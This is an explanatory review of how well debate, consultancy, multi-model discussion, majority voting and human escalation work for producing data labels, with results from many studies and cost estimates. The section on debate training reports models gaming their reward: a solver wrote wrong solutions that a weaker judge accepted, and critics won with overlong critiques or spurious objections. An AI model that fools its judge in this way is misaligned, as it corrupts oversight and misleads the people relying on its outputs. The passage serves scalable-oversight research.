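The first clear success used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters at New York University, to argue about stories that the judges could not read. Judges chose the correct answer of two in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. An opponent helped because dishonest advisers could otherwise leave out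 the passages that proved them wrong, and in consultancies these advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time.

With GPT-4 as the debater, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was unconvincing when it argued for a wrong answer. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

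Khan and colleagues got better results with GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 arguments for every turn, and a second model picked the most persuasive. A GPT-4-Turbo judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right 48% of the time, which is about chance. Reading a debate raised its accuracy to 76%. Human judges were right 60% of the time without a debate and 88% with one. With consultancy, the model judge was right 54% of the time and human judges 78%. Letting the human judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to their accuracy.

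In both studies the judge had no access to the story, so a debate could help simply by supplying quotations. *On scalable oversight* tested whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden. The researchers used nine sets of questions. Some had a source that only the debaters could read, while others, such as mathematics and logic problems, gave everyone the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged. Debate beat consultancy on mathematics and logic as well as on the hidden texts. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the source was hidden, except with the weakest judge. When nothing was hidden, one of the weaker judges gained a little from debate, another showed no significant change, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse as a judge.

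Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because half of the advisers argue for the wrong answer. The relevant comparison is with asking the judge directly, which someone who needs labels can always do.

### Experiments with current models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates with much stronger models and no hidden source. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. By design, about half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%, which would still leave more than a third of the labels wrong.

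The model judges started with much higher accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debates to 90.4% afterwards, cutting its errors by over a third. It was the only one of five commercial models to improve significantly when not instructed to hold a particular belief. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, roughly chance level.

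Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such uneven results. They had stronger models solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and weaker models judge whether the solutions were right. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and a single critique produced nearly all of the improvement. This explanation is promising but not established, because they tested only five pairs.

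All of these experiments used prompts alone to make the models debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was right. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

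Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the true answers. Before the researchers limited critique length, the critic had learned to write ever longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

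### What these accuracies mean for labels

The table shows how often judges picked the right one of two answers.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
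| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% | No source |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | – | 90.4% | No source |

The rise in judge accuracy from 48% to 76% is a success for research on supervision, but at 76% accuracy a set of 50,000 labels would contain 12,000 errors. At the 88% that human judges reached, it would contain 6,000. The same GPT-4-Turbo judge would make 3,750 errors if it could read the story. These questions were unusually hard because Khan and colleagues kept only those that most hurried readers had missed. Simpler items should produce fewer errors, whether or not the judge can read the story.

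When the judge is a model, having it read the source also takes less compute than running a debate. In a three-round debate, each debater needs the story for every turn, so the debaters process it six times, while a judge would process it only once. When the source fits into the judge's input, as nearly all interviews and articles now do, the judge should have it. A debate is then worth running only if it points out things the judge would have missed. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate's advantage on these stories weakened once the judge could see the text.

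If a project needs a person's decision on a long document, though, a debate with checked quotations could save most of the reading time. At 250 words a minute, a person reads a story of about 5,000 words in 20 minutes and a 900-word transcript in less than four. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who read only the transcript were right 88% of the time, while an earlier group who read the full stories reached 89% on a similar but less strictly filtered set of questions. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people raised the accuracy of debate to between 95% and 98%.

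### When neither answer is right

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, one of the two candidates was always correct. A real project has no such guarantee. If c is the probability that the right answer is among the candidates, and a is the judge's accuracy when it is, then

P(correct label) = c × a

If c is 0.9 and a is 0.88, 79% of the labels are right, and even a perfect judge would raise that only to 90%. On difficult items, c may be much lower. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the debaters in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, solved only 60.5% of the visual puzzles on its own.

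Even a carefully made test has questions without a good answer. After their debates, participants in Michael and colleagues' study rated about 13% of the official answers as ambiguous or wrong. On those questions, judges had to guess what the question writer had in mind.

A project can let the judge answer "neither", or use the format with a proposer and a critic, in which the judge can reject an answer without having a better one. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, but they also saw that debate becomes useless if admitting ignorance always wins. Including some pairs in which both answers are known to be wrong can show whether a judge uses "neither" sensibly.

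### When one debater is more persuasive

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

averaged over debates in which each defends either answer. With the same method of selecting arguments, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 a rating of −60, so GPT-4-Turbo should win 76% of the debates between them, although it would be defending the right answer in only half.

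Suppose half of a project's comments are toxic and the stronger model always defends "toxic". If these ratings carried over to this task, the judge would call 76% of the comments toxic, and at least 26% of the labels would be wrong. This error is systematic, so running more debates would not reduce it. Using the same model on both sides avoids it. If a project wants two different models, it should assign their sides at random or have them debate each item twice, swapping sides the second time.

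When Khan and colleagues made both debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. Making a single adviser more persuasive made judges less accurate. The stronger debaters also used longer quotations, and more quotations that passed the check, which suggests that persuasiveness helped because debaters had to use evidence to persuade. *On scalable oversight* found only a small benefit from stronger debaters, and no clear trend on questions without a hidden source.

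The true side's advantage may also come partly from how developers train models. Models trained to be honest tend to argue badly for false answers, as GPT-4 did in Michael and colleagues' consultancies. A debate between models that argue equally well for true and false answers would be a harder test.

### When the judge is weak

A judge has to be able to tell a sound objection from an empty one. In the two pairs of models that gained nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic's presence made the judge less careful. The share of cases in which the judge checked the solution fell by tens of percentage points, and the judge treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

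A very strong judge may not need the debate. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten standard tests with no hidden information, and on nine of the ten it did worse than when it answered directly. GPT-5.2's improvement shows that a capable judge can still benefit from debate, at least when a debater may know something the judge doesn't.

Elasky and colleagues' rule lets a project use a small test to predict whether debate is likely to help. The critic and the judge independently mark the same few hundred answers from a trusted sample as right or wrong. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, debate is unlikely to be worth paying for. If the critic is clearly more accurate, the project should also consider using its verdicts as the labels, since the judge is the weaker model.

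## Producing labels by having models argue until they agree

Consensus debate, in which models revise their labels after reading one another's reasons, suits schemes with many possible labels because nobody has to pick two candidate labels in advance. A majority vote has the same advantage and costs less, so a project mainly needs to know whether the discussion improves on the vote.

### How to run a consensus debate

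*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version designed for labelling. Three models get the same guidelines and item, and each reasons step by step before giving a label. If the labels match, a program accepts them. If they differ, the program puts all the labels and reasons into a discussion history. Each model reads the history along with the guidelines and the item, then labels the item again. This repeats until the models agree or have had two rounds of discussion. If they still disagree, the project uses the most common label. It needs another rule, such as escalation, for items where all three labels differ.

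*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) illustrates the exchange with a school math problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and two copies of ChatGPT have to find the total number of gems. One copy guesses the number of rubies and answers 225. The other calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. After reading this solution, the first copy corrects the rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. It reaches 595 only after another round.

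### Choosing the models, rounds and positions

Motger and colleagues found that most debate systems have every model read every other model's full reply and decide the result by vote. Researchers adopted this design by convention and seldom compared it with alternatives, so the evidence on individual design choices is patchy.

Three to seven models seem to be enough. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose with up to four models and fell with more. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) recommends seven as the best balance of accuracy and cost.

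Most of the benefit comes from the first exchange. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), ten mixed teams of small models averaged 84.6% before any exchange and 87.2% after one, and further rounds added nothing. Hu and colleagues stop a debate when the number of correct models has barely changed for two rounds in a row. Their debates ended after two to eight rounds and lost at most about one percentage point compared with running all ten rounds. But counting correct models requires an answer key, so a labelling project would have to choose its number of rounds using a sample with trusted labels.

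Models from different families are less likely to start with the same mistake, but adding a weak model can make the group's results worse. Wunderlich and colleagues tested this with mixture-of-agents, a related method in which models repeatedly combine the previous round's answers and one model writes the final answer. Three large models scored 70.1%, while three large and two small ones scored 67.5%. A cheaper way to add variety is to give copies of one model different roles. When Du and colleagues told the copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on a general knowledge test rose from 71.1% to 74.2%.

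The models should be free to choose their own labels. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that collaborative debates are consistently more accurate than adversarial ones. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested a format in which a "devil" has to contradict an "angel" even when the angel is right, and the final answers were worse than the angel's first answers.

In free debate, models have the opposite weakness and give in too easily. Du and colleagues noticed that their models were "agreeable", and found that prompts encouraging them to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better answers. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that aiming for consensus filters out useful disagreement, while competition rewards misleading arguments. Having models share truthful, informative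 messages worked better than either approach for finding errors. A labelling prompt could similarly have each model name the sentence or guideline that made it change its label.

### What a debate costs

If n models answer and then revise r times, a debate takes

calls = n × (1 + r)

When three models each answer once and revise twice, the debate takes nine model calls, while a vote among their first answers takes three. A fair comparison therefore uses a vote over nine answers.

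Even then, the debate costs more, because the models have to process each other's replies. Suppose the guidelines and interview total 1,500 tokens (the word fragments providers charge by) and each reply is 300. Nine separate votes require 13,500 input tokens. In the debate, the three first answers require 4,500, and the six revisions require 2,400 each, because the input for each includes the three latest replies. The total is 18,900, or 40% more, for the same number of calls. If the input also includes the older replies, the increase is 60%.

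When a model has a fixed number of tokens for reading and reasoning together, reading also takes away from reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) expresses this as

g(n) = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

where g is what remains for the model's own reasoning, W is the budget, q and c are costs that a vote has too, and m is the length of each other model's message. On this account, debate can beat a vote only if the messages help the model reach answers that it could not have reached by thinking longer.

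Most projects can save money by starting a debate only when the first answers differ. If three models agree on 80% of the items and use all nine calls on the rest, the average is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2 calls per item

A vote can save just as much by collecting six more answers only for the disputed items.

### Debate against a majority vote

Du and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate for two rounds. On arithmetic, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a majority vote 69% and the debate 81.8%. On school mathematics, the vote was right 81% of the time and the debate 85%. In some debates, every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the starting answers could not have done. These results made the method popular, but each test had only a hundred problems, and the debate used at least twice as many replies as the vote.

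Debate's advantage looked much less certain when Smit and colleagues compared Du's method with voting on seven multiple-choice datasets, also using GPT-3.5. With each method at its best settings, debate did better on two datasets, tied on two and did worse on three. Its results depended heavily on the settings, and good settings for one dataset often did not work on another. A project that uses debate should therefore tune it on the kind of items it needs to label.

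Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of a small model on seven tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote among the copies' first answers 76.9%. The vote used five model calls and the debate fifteen. The same form of debate got worse with more discussion, averaging 70.5% after five rounds. Debate did slightly better than voting on medical and common-sense questions, but much worse on arithmetic.

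One of the seven tasks was strictly a labelling task, in which the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. With both small models that Choi and colleagues tested, every method scored between 44% and 54%, about as well as guessing. Voting and discussion did not make up for the models' inability to predict people's preferences.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which tested 23 small models, three copies of a model debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of the four tasks, but did no better than a vote of nine answers, which used the same budget. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that mostly cancelled out.

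Wunderlich and colleagues report the best equal-budget result for debate. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model from 2024, on 1,000 difficult questions from many subjects, and matched the methods by estimated computing time. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a vote among ten answers, 70% for a debate among four copies and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents. Debate beat voting by 13 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points. They recommend voting for computing budgets up to about three times that of a single answer.

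They also found that a stronger model helps more than either method. No arrangement of Llama 8B reached 53%, even with more computing time than a single answer from Llama 70B. Extra computing helped most on hard questions, which the large model rarely solved alone. Accuracy on these more than doubled, from 8.4% to 17.4%, but that is still too low for usable labels, so these questions need a better model or a person.

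Hu and colleagues provide the main evidence that debate beats voting. They had seven copies of a model judge answers and solve reasoning problems. Debate among the copies beat a vote among them in 15 of 22 comparisons, though often by less than the margin of error. It helped most on tasks where the copies' first answers varied. The debates could last ten rounds, so debate was allowed much more computation than voting.

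| Study | Model and task | Vote | Debate | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 69.0% | 81.8% | Debate used at least twice as many replies |
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven tasks | 76.9% | 73.8% | Debate used three times as many calls |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, choosing the reply that follows instructions | 77.8% | 81.8% | Debate could last ten rounds |
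| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning problems | 81.8% | 74.0% | Debate could last ten rounds |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, difficult questions | 68.7% | 70.0% | About equal |

Some of debate's apparent effect may come from giving a model a second try. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with having models revise their own answers without seeing any others. On hard general knowledge questions, solitary revision did at least as well as debate with all three models tested. But in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments, a model that revised its own work did worse than one that answered once, so solitary revision is not a reliable substitute for debate.

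These results favour voting as the default. Debate is worth trying on items where the first answers vary and a good reason, such as a sentence that one model overlooked, could settle the disagreement. However, the equal-budget tests used small or older models, and Wunderlich and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, so the results could be different for the strongest models of late 2026.

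### Why discussion alone may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. They represent a model's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose there are two answers, with a weight of 6 on the right one and 4 on the wrong one. The model then has a 60% chance of giving the right answer.

Five such models answer, and each reads all five answers. In their theory, reading an answer adds 1 to its weight. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the average new belief in the right answer is

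(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

which is where it started. The same happens with any numbers. If the weights add up to S, the belief in the right answer is p, and the model reads m answers from models with the same belief, then

expected new belief = (S × p + m × p) / (S + m) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can still raise or lower the belief. It rises to 11/15 (73%) if all five answers happen to be right and falls to 7/15 (47%) if only one is. These changes cancel out over many debates.

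A majority vote improves on 60% because it combines five separate attempts. The chance that at least three of the five are right is 68.3%. If the models discuss their answers once before voting, the chance drops slightly to 67.5%, because an unlucky first round misleads all of them.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that models only count answers. A model that could recognise a good reason would give more weight to right answers than to wrong ones, so its expected belief in the right answer would rise. Advocates of debate hope models will do this. Choi and colleagues' experiments give the theory some support, since the average accuracy of their individual models stayed roughly flat from round to round.

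Hu and colleagues prove the opposite, that debate beats a vote, from different assumptions. They assume that the correct understanding of a task always fits it better than any mistaken one, and that at least one model starts with the correct understanding. Good reasoning then persuades the other models. The two proofs don't contradict each other. Which one applies depends on whether the models can tell good reasons from bad ones on the items being labeled.

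### When the majority shares a misconception

Hu and colleagues' first assumption fails when models have learned the same mistake. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, study this case. In their theory, a model first infers an interpretation of the item, which they call a concept, and then answers accordingly. Other models' replies shift this inference. The weight of an interpretation θ is proportional to

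P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

Here P(θ) is how plausible the interpretation is in advance, x is the item, and z₁ to zₙ are the replies. The item appears in this product once, while every reply adds another factor.

In the General Motors example, four models on a panel of five accept rounded figures, while the fifth starts with odds of 1 to 2 that rounding is acceptable. Suppose a reply that picks the rounded summary is three times as likely if rounding is acceptable, and a reply that picks the exact one is three times as likely if it isn't. The fifth model has four replies for rounding and its own against, which together multiply its odds by 3⁴ / 3 = 27. The odds become 27 to 2, so it abandons the right answer with about 93% confidence that rounding is acceptable.

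Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical models grows, the chance that another round of debate changes their leading interpretation approaches zero. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more of the models share a misconception. Adding models is unlikely to help if they learned from similar data. Estornell and Liu's remedies include showing each model only the most varied replies and asking a model to look for misconceptions and refute them. They report that these changes improved debate on four standard tests.

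A majority vote would also get this item wrong, by four to one, but the votes would show that one model dissented. The debate would probably end in unanimous agreement. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, usually either all seven models were right after two rounds or all seven were wrong. A project should therefore store the first answers as well as the final label, because the original split may be the only sign that an item was difficult.

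### Three models discuss expert labels

Tseng and colleagues tested consensus debate on labeling that projects would otherwise give to experts. They took 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. The tasks included deciding whether a sentence suggested tighter or looser monetary policy, and naming the function of a passage in a legal decision. Experts had agreed on the original labels. The models were from 2024 and early 2025.

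On average, GPT-4o was right 67.8% of the time with a single answer and 68.5% with a majority vote over five of its own answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only 0.2 percentage points from the same kind of vote. If a model misinterprets the guidelines, asking it again usually produces the same misinterpretation.

In all three panels the researchers tried, discussion among three different models did better than a vote on their first answers. This is good evidence that models can benefit from one another's reasons, although the vote used three answers and the discussion up to nine. Nobody tested whether a vote on nine answers from the same three models would have done as well.

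The panels still fell short of the upper limit that Tseng and colleagues estimated by assuming that a discussion can find the right label only if at least one model starts with it. Du's debates show exceptions, but the assumption is a reasonable approximation for a fixed list of labels. The panels fell short partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned at length before answering, rarely changed its label even when another model had the right one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily, but often abandoned correct labels too. A model that rarely changes its label can therefore decide the outcome even when it isn't the most accurate one on that item.

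Fewer than ten items remained unsettled after two rounds, and agreement was nearly perfect on all five datasets, including the legal decisions, where no model had labelled even half of the passages correctly on its own. If a project sends its experts only the items still disputed after the discussion, they will see very few of the errors.

### What opinion questions can show

Discussion with other models doesn't always change a model's answer. Qian had current models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys in groups of two or three. Before each reply, Qian told the model to be friendly, told it to be hostile, or gave no instruction about tone. Under friendly instructions, models reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet each model's final choice matched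 its first in 92% to 97% of cases, depending on the group.

A discussion can improve the reasons stored with a label without changing the label. In one case, two models were asked whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl, and both chose "completely disagree". One then criticised the other's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. The other model accepted the criticism and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer.

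Forcing the models to disagree made little difference. When Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's main conclusion, the other changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in an ordinary discussion. Mixing model families produced more open disagreement but no more changes of option. Qian suggests giving the models different information or tools, since models given the same prompt rarely add anything new to the discussion.

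For factual labels, a stopping rule should compare the labels themselves, because a phrase such as "I strongly agree" may reflect the tone of the prompt. Qian's finding that answers stayed stable is harder to apply to factual labels. The study used opinion questions, which have no correct answer, so it could not show whether discussion improves answers, and a model that kept its opinion was not making a mistake. On a factual item, one model can point to the $10.6 billion in the interview, which gives the others a good reason to change their answers. Tseng and colleagues' panels did reach agreement within two rounds when their task had expert answers.

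## Sending disputed items to people

When models agree on most items, a project can accept those labels and pay people to settle the rest. This works only if the items sent to people are mostly the ones the models would have got wrong. The project therefore needs a good signal for choosing which items to send, such as a model's low confidence in its own label or disagreement that remains after a debate.

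### Escalating when a model is unsure

A project can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, or read the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label. With older models, neither was a good guide to whether the label matched people's judgment. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo choose the better of two chatbot replies, then paired choices that matched people's judgment with choices that didn't. The model's stated confidence was higher for the matching choice in only 55% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model's probabilities did better, at 64%. The best method had the model imitate five annotators from examples of labels and averaged the results, which gave 72%.

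A model's confidence can also be consistently too high or too low. If a model gives a group of search results an 80% chance of being relevant and only half of them are, people should check those results first. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called LARA that corrects for this. LARA starts by sending people the items on which the model's top two labels are closest in probability. It fits a simple statistical model to their answers to correct the probabilities, then uses the corrected probabilities to choose the next items and, at the end, to label everything that people have not seen.

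LARA was tested on collections of search results that people had already labelled in full. The score measures how closely a ranking of search systems based on the new labels matches the original ranking, with 1 meaning the same order. On one collection of 86,829 items, the model's labels alone scored 0.788. Having people label the 1,357 items with the least certain raw probabilities raised the score only to 0.794, barely better than having them label random items. LARA raised it to 0.882 with the same amount of human work, so most of the benefit came from using the human labels to correct the model's other labels. On two newer collections, where the model's labels alone already scored about 0.95, LARA made little difference.

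### Escalating when two models still disagree

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, use disagreement to decide which items to send to people. Their system, DREAM, decides whether a passage is relevant to a search question, meaning that the passage supports at least one of the question's known answers.

The debaters are two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024. One starts from the position that the passage is relevant and the other from the position that it isn't. In each round, each copy responds to the other's case, quotes the decisive evidence and gives a label, and either can change its position. If the labels match, the debate ends and the project accepts the label. If they still differ after two rounds, three crowd workers read the passage and the debate, and the majority decides.

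For a test, specialists labelled 700 passages, 212 as relevant and 488 as irrelevant. Ban and colleagues measured recall for each class, which is the share of its passages that get the right label, and averaged the two to get balanced accuracy. The scores in the table cover only the passages that each method did not escalate.

| Method | Recall, relevant passages | Recall, irrelevant passages | Balanced accuracy | Sent to people |
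|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, three per item | 97.8% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 100% |
| One model, no escalation | 97.5% | 50.2% | 73.9% | 0% |
| LARA | 89.6% | 74.5% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| LARA | 98.4% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 50% |
| DREAM | 98.4% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 3.5% |

The single model labeled half of the irrelevant passages relevant, and debate corrected most of these mistakes. DREAM's balanced accuracy over all 700 items was 95.1% when crowd workers settled the disputed ones and 93.3% when another call to Llama did.

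The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage. The single model had to answer true or false without explanation, while the debaters reasoned, quoted evidence and cost about seven times as much. A majority vote, or one model that reasoned before answering, might have closed part of the gap, but neither was tested. LARA was also at a disadvantage because it learns from the items it escalates, and escalating 3.5% of 700 items gave it only about 25 labels. The specialists who made the answer key read a smaller Llama model's arguments for and against each passage, which may have biased their labels towards the answers Llama models tend to give. Disagreement that survives debate is still a promising signal for choosing which items to send to people, and unlike LARA, it needs no human labels to get started.

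Ban and colleagues then used DREAM to repair parts of two widely used search benchmarks. People had marked 6,976 passages as relevant to the 3,657 questions but had never checked most of the others, which the benchmarks counted as irrelevant. The researchers collected the top ten results from 25 search systems and dropped those that three models all labeled irrelevant, which left 116,622 passages to label. The debaters agreed on about 104,400 after one round and 8,100 more after the second. Crowd workers labeled the remaining 4,056 for about $506. The debates cost around $55, based on the researchers' estimate of 0.047 cents each, so the 3.5% of passages sent to people accounted for about 90% of the total cost.

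DREAM marked 29,824 more passages as relevant, more than four times as many as the benchmarks had. Adding them changed the rankings of 20 of the 25 search systems. But if DREAM made mistakes at the same rate as in the test, several thousand of these passages are irrelevant.

### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose a project uses DREAM to label 100,000 passages, and the share that are relevant is the same as in the test. DREAM would send about 3,500 of them to people. Crowd workers would settle these for around $440 at the price Ban and colleagues paid. Having three experts judge each passage, at a combined $14.25 per passage, would cost about $50,000.

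The debaters agree on the other 96,500. If the disputes are spread evenly over both classes, about 29,200 of these passages are relevant and 67,300 are irrelevant. DREAM mislabels 1.6% of the relevant ones and 8.1% of the irrelevant ones:

wrong labels = 0.016 × 29,200 + 0.081 × 67,300 ≈ 5,900

In a separate check of items on which the debaters agreed after one round, Ban and colleagues found lower error rates, between 3.9% and 5.1% depending on how long the debate continued. At those rates, 3,800 to 4,900 labels would be wrong. By either estimate, thousands of errors stay in the data without human review.

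More accurate reviewers would hardly help. Crowd workers who read the debates had a balanced accuracy of 92%, so they would get roughly 280 of the 3,500 disputed items wrong. Even if they made no mistakes, more than nine-tenths of all errors would remain.

A low escalation rate doesn't mean that the labels are good. When Ban and colleagues used two copies of another model, Qwen2.5-72B, only 2.6% of items remained in dispute. But among the items the copies agreed on, Qwen missed 17.2% of the relevant passages, compared with 1.6% for Llama. Someone who looked only at the disputed items would have thought Qwen was doing better. Four copies of Llama sent 11.2% of the items to people and were slightly less accurate on the rest than two copies.

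A project therefore also has to review a random sample of the agreed items. In the example, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 60 errors, or about 40 at the lower rate. It would also show that about one in six of the agreed "relevant" labels are wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the agreed "irrelevant" ones. The project could then spend its remaining budget checking "relevant" labels. These proportions change a lot when one class is rare, so the sample has to come from the project's own data.

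It makes sense to mix the sampled items with the disputed ones and hide the models' labels. A reviewer who knows that two models gave an item the same label has a reason to read it less carefully.

### A guarantee for the accepted labels

With a set of human labels, a project can also choose its escalation threshold so that the accepted labels meet a target. Jung and colleagues developed a method that guarantees

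P(model's label = people's label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the lowest confidence at which the project accepts a label, and α is the share of disagreement with people that it will tolerate. The guarantee can still fail if the human-labelled items happen to be unrepresentative. The project chooses how much of this risk to accept, and Jung and colleagues chose 10%.

The project first has people label about 500 items of the same kind. It starts with a very high threshold, counts how often the accepted labels differ from people's, and calculates a plausible upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It keeps lowering the threshold as long as this limit stays below α. Suppose α is 10% and 300 items pass a certain threshold. If 20 of their labels differ from people's, the upper limit is about 9% and the threshold is acceptable. If 25 differ, the threshold is too low because the upper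 limit is nearly 11%, even though the observed rate is only 8.3%.

If a model's confidence in its label falls below the threshold, the item goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If the strongest model is also unsure, the item gets no machine label, and a labelling project would send it to a person. Jung and colleagues tested this with three models from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people. The method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting every label to which GPT-4-turbo gave at least 90% confidence met it in only 42%.

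The method accepted labels for 55.7% of the summary pairs, which would leave people to label the other 44.3%, compared with 3.5% for DREAM. The difference is partly due to the task, because people often disagree about which summary is better. In a test on chatbot replies, people agreed less on the items the models had left unlabelled (81.5%) than on those they had labelled (90.2%). Many escalated preference items are probably close calls, so it is worth recording how people's answers split.

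The guarantee covers agreement with the human labels, including any mistakes in them, across the accepted items as a whole. It assumes that later items resemble the first 500, although it held up when the replies came from chatbots outside the original set. It works with any reasonable measure of confidence, so a project could probably combine it with debate, for example by treating first-round agreement as a stronger signal than second-round agreement.

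### A large bank and a 20-minute review

JPMorgan Chase has used several models together to label customers' messages since 2025. *MAFA*, by Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem, describes the system, which assigns each message to a category such as a type of request. Four GPT-4o agents, each with different information and examples, suggest categories, and a fifth acts as judge and ranks the suggestions. The agents don't debate. The system accepts the 85% of labels with high confidence and the 10% with medium confidence, but flags the latter for occasional audits. The remaining 5% go to people, who can see the system's suggestions and reasons.

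The system's labels agree with human annotators' 86% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another only 72% of the time. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how accurate the labels are. If the annotators were right about 80% of the messages, the system's accuracy could be from 66% to 94%, depending on whether the system or the annotators were right when the two differed. On the bank's own test set, the system's first choice was correct 83.7% of the time, compared with 69.9% for a single agent.

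Judging by its numbers, the bank also seems to accept many labels without review that people would dispute. If the 86% applies to all messages, people would choose a different category for 14% of them, but they review only 5%. At least nine of every 14 disagreements must then be among the labels that the system accepts, and auditing only the medium-confidence group would miss any disagreements in the largest group.

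Hegazy and colleagues estimate that the system saves 5,187 hours of work a year, cautiously assuming that people review 30% of the labels. They found that 42% of the system's errors were on messages about products or services that no category covered. Letting the agents answer "none of these" could send such messages to people, who could then add a category.

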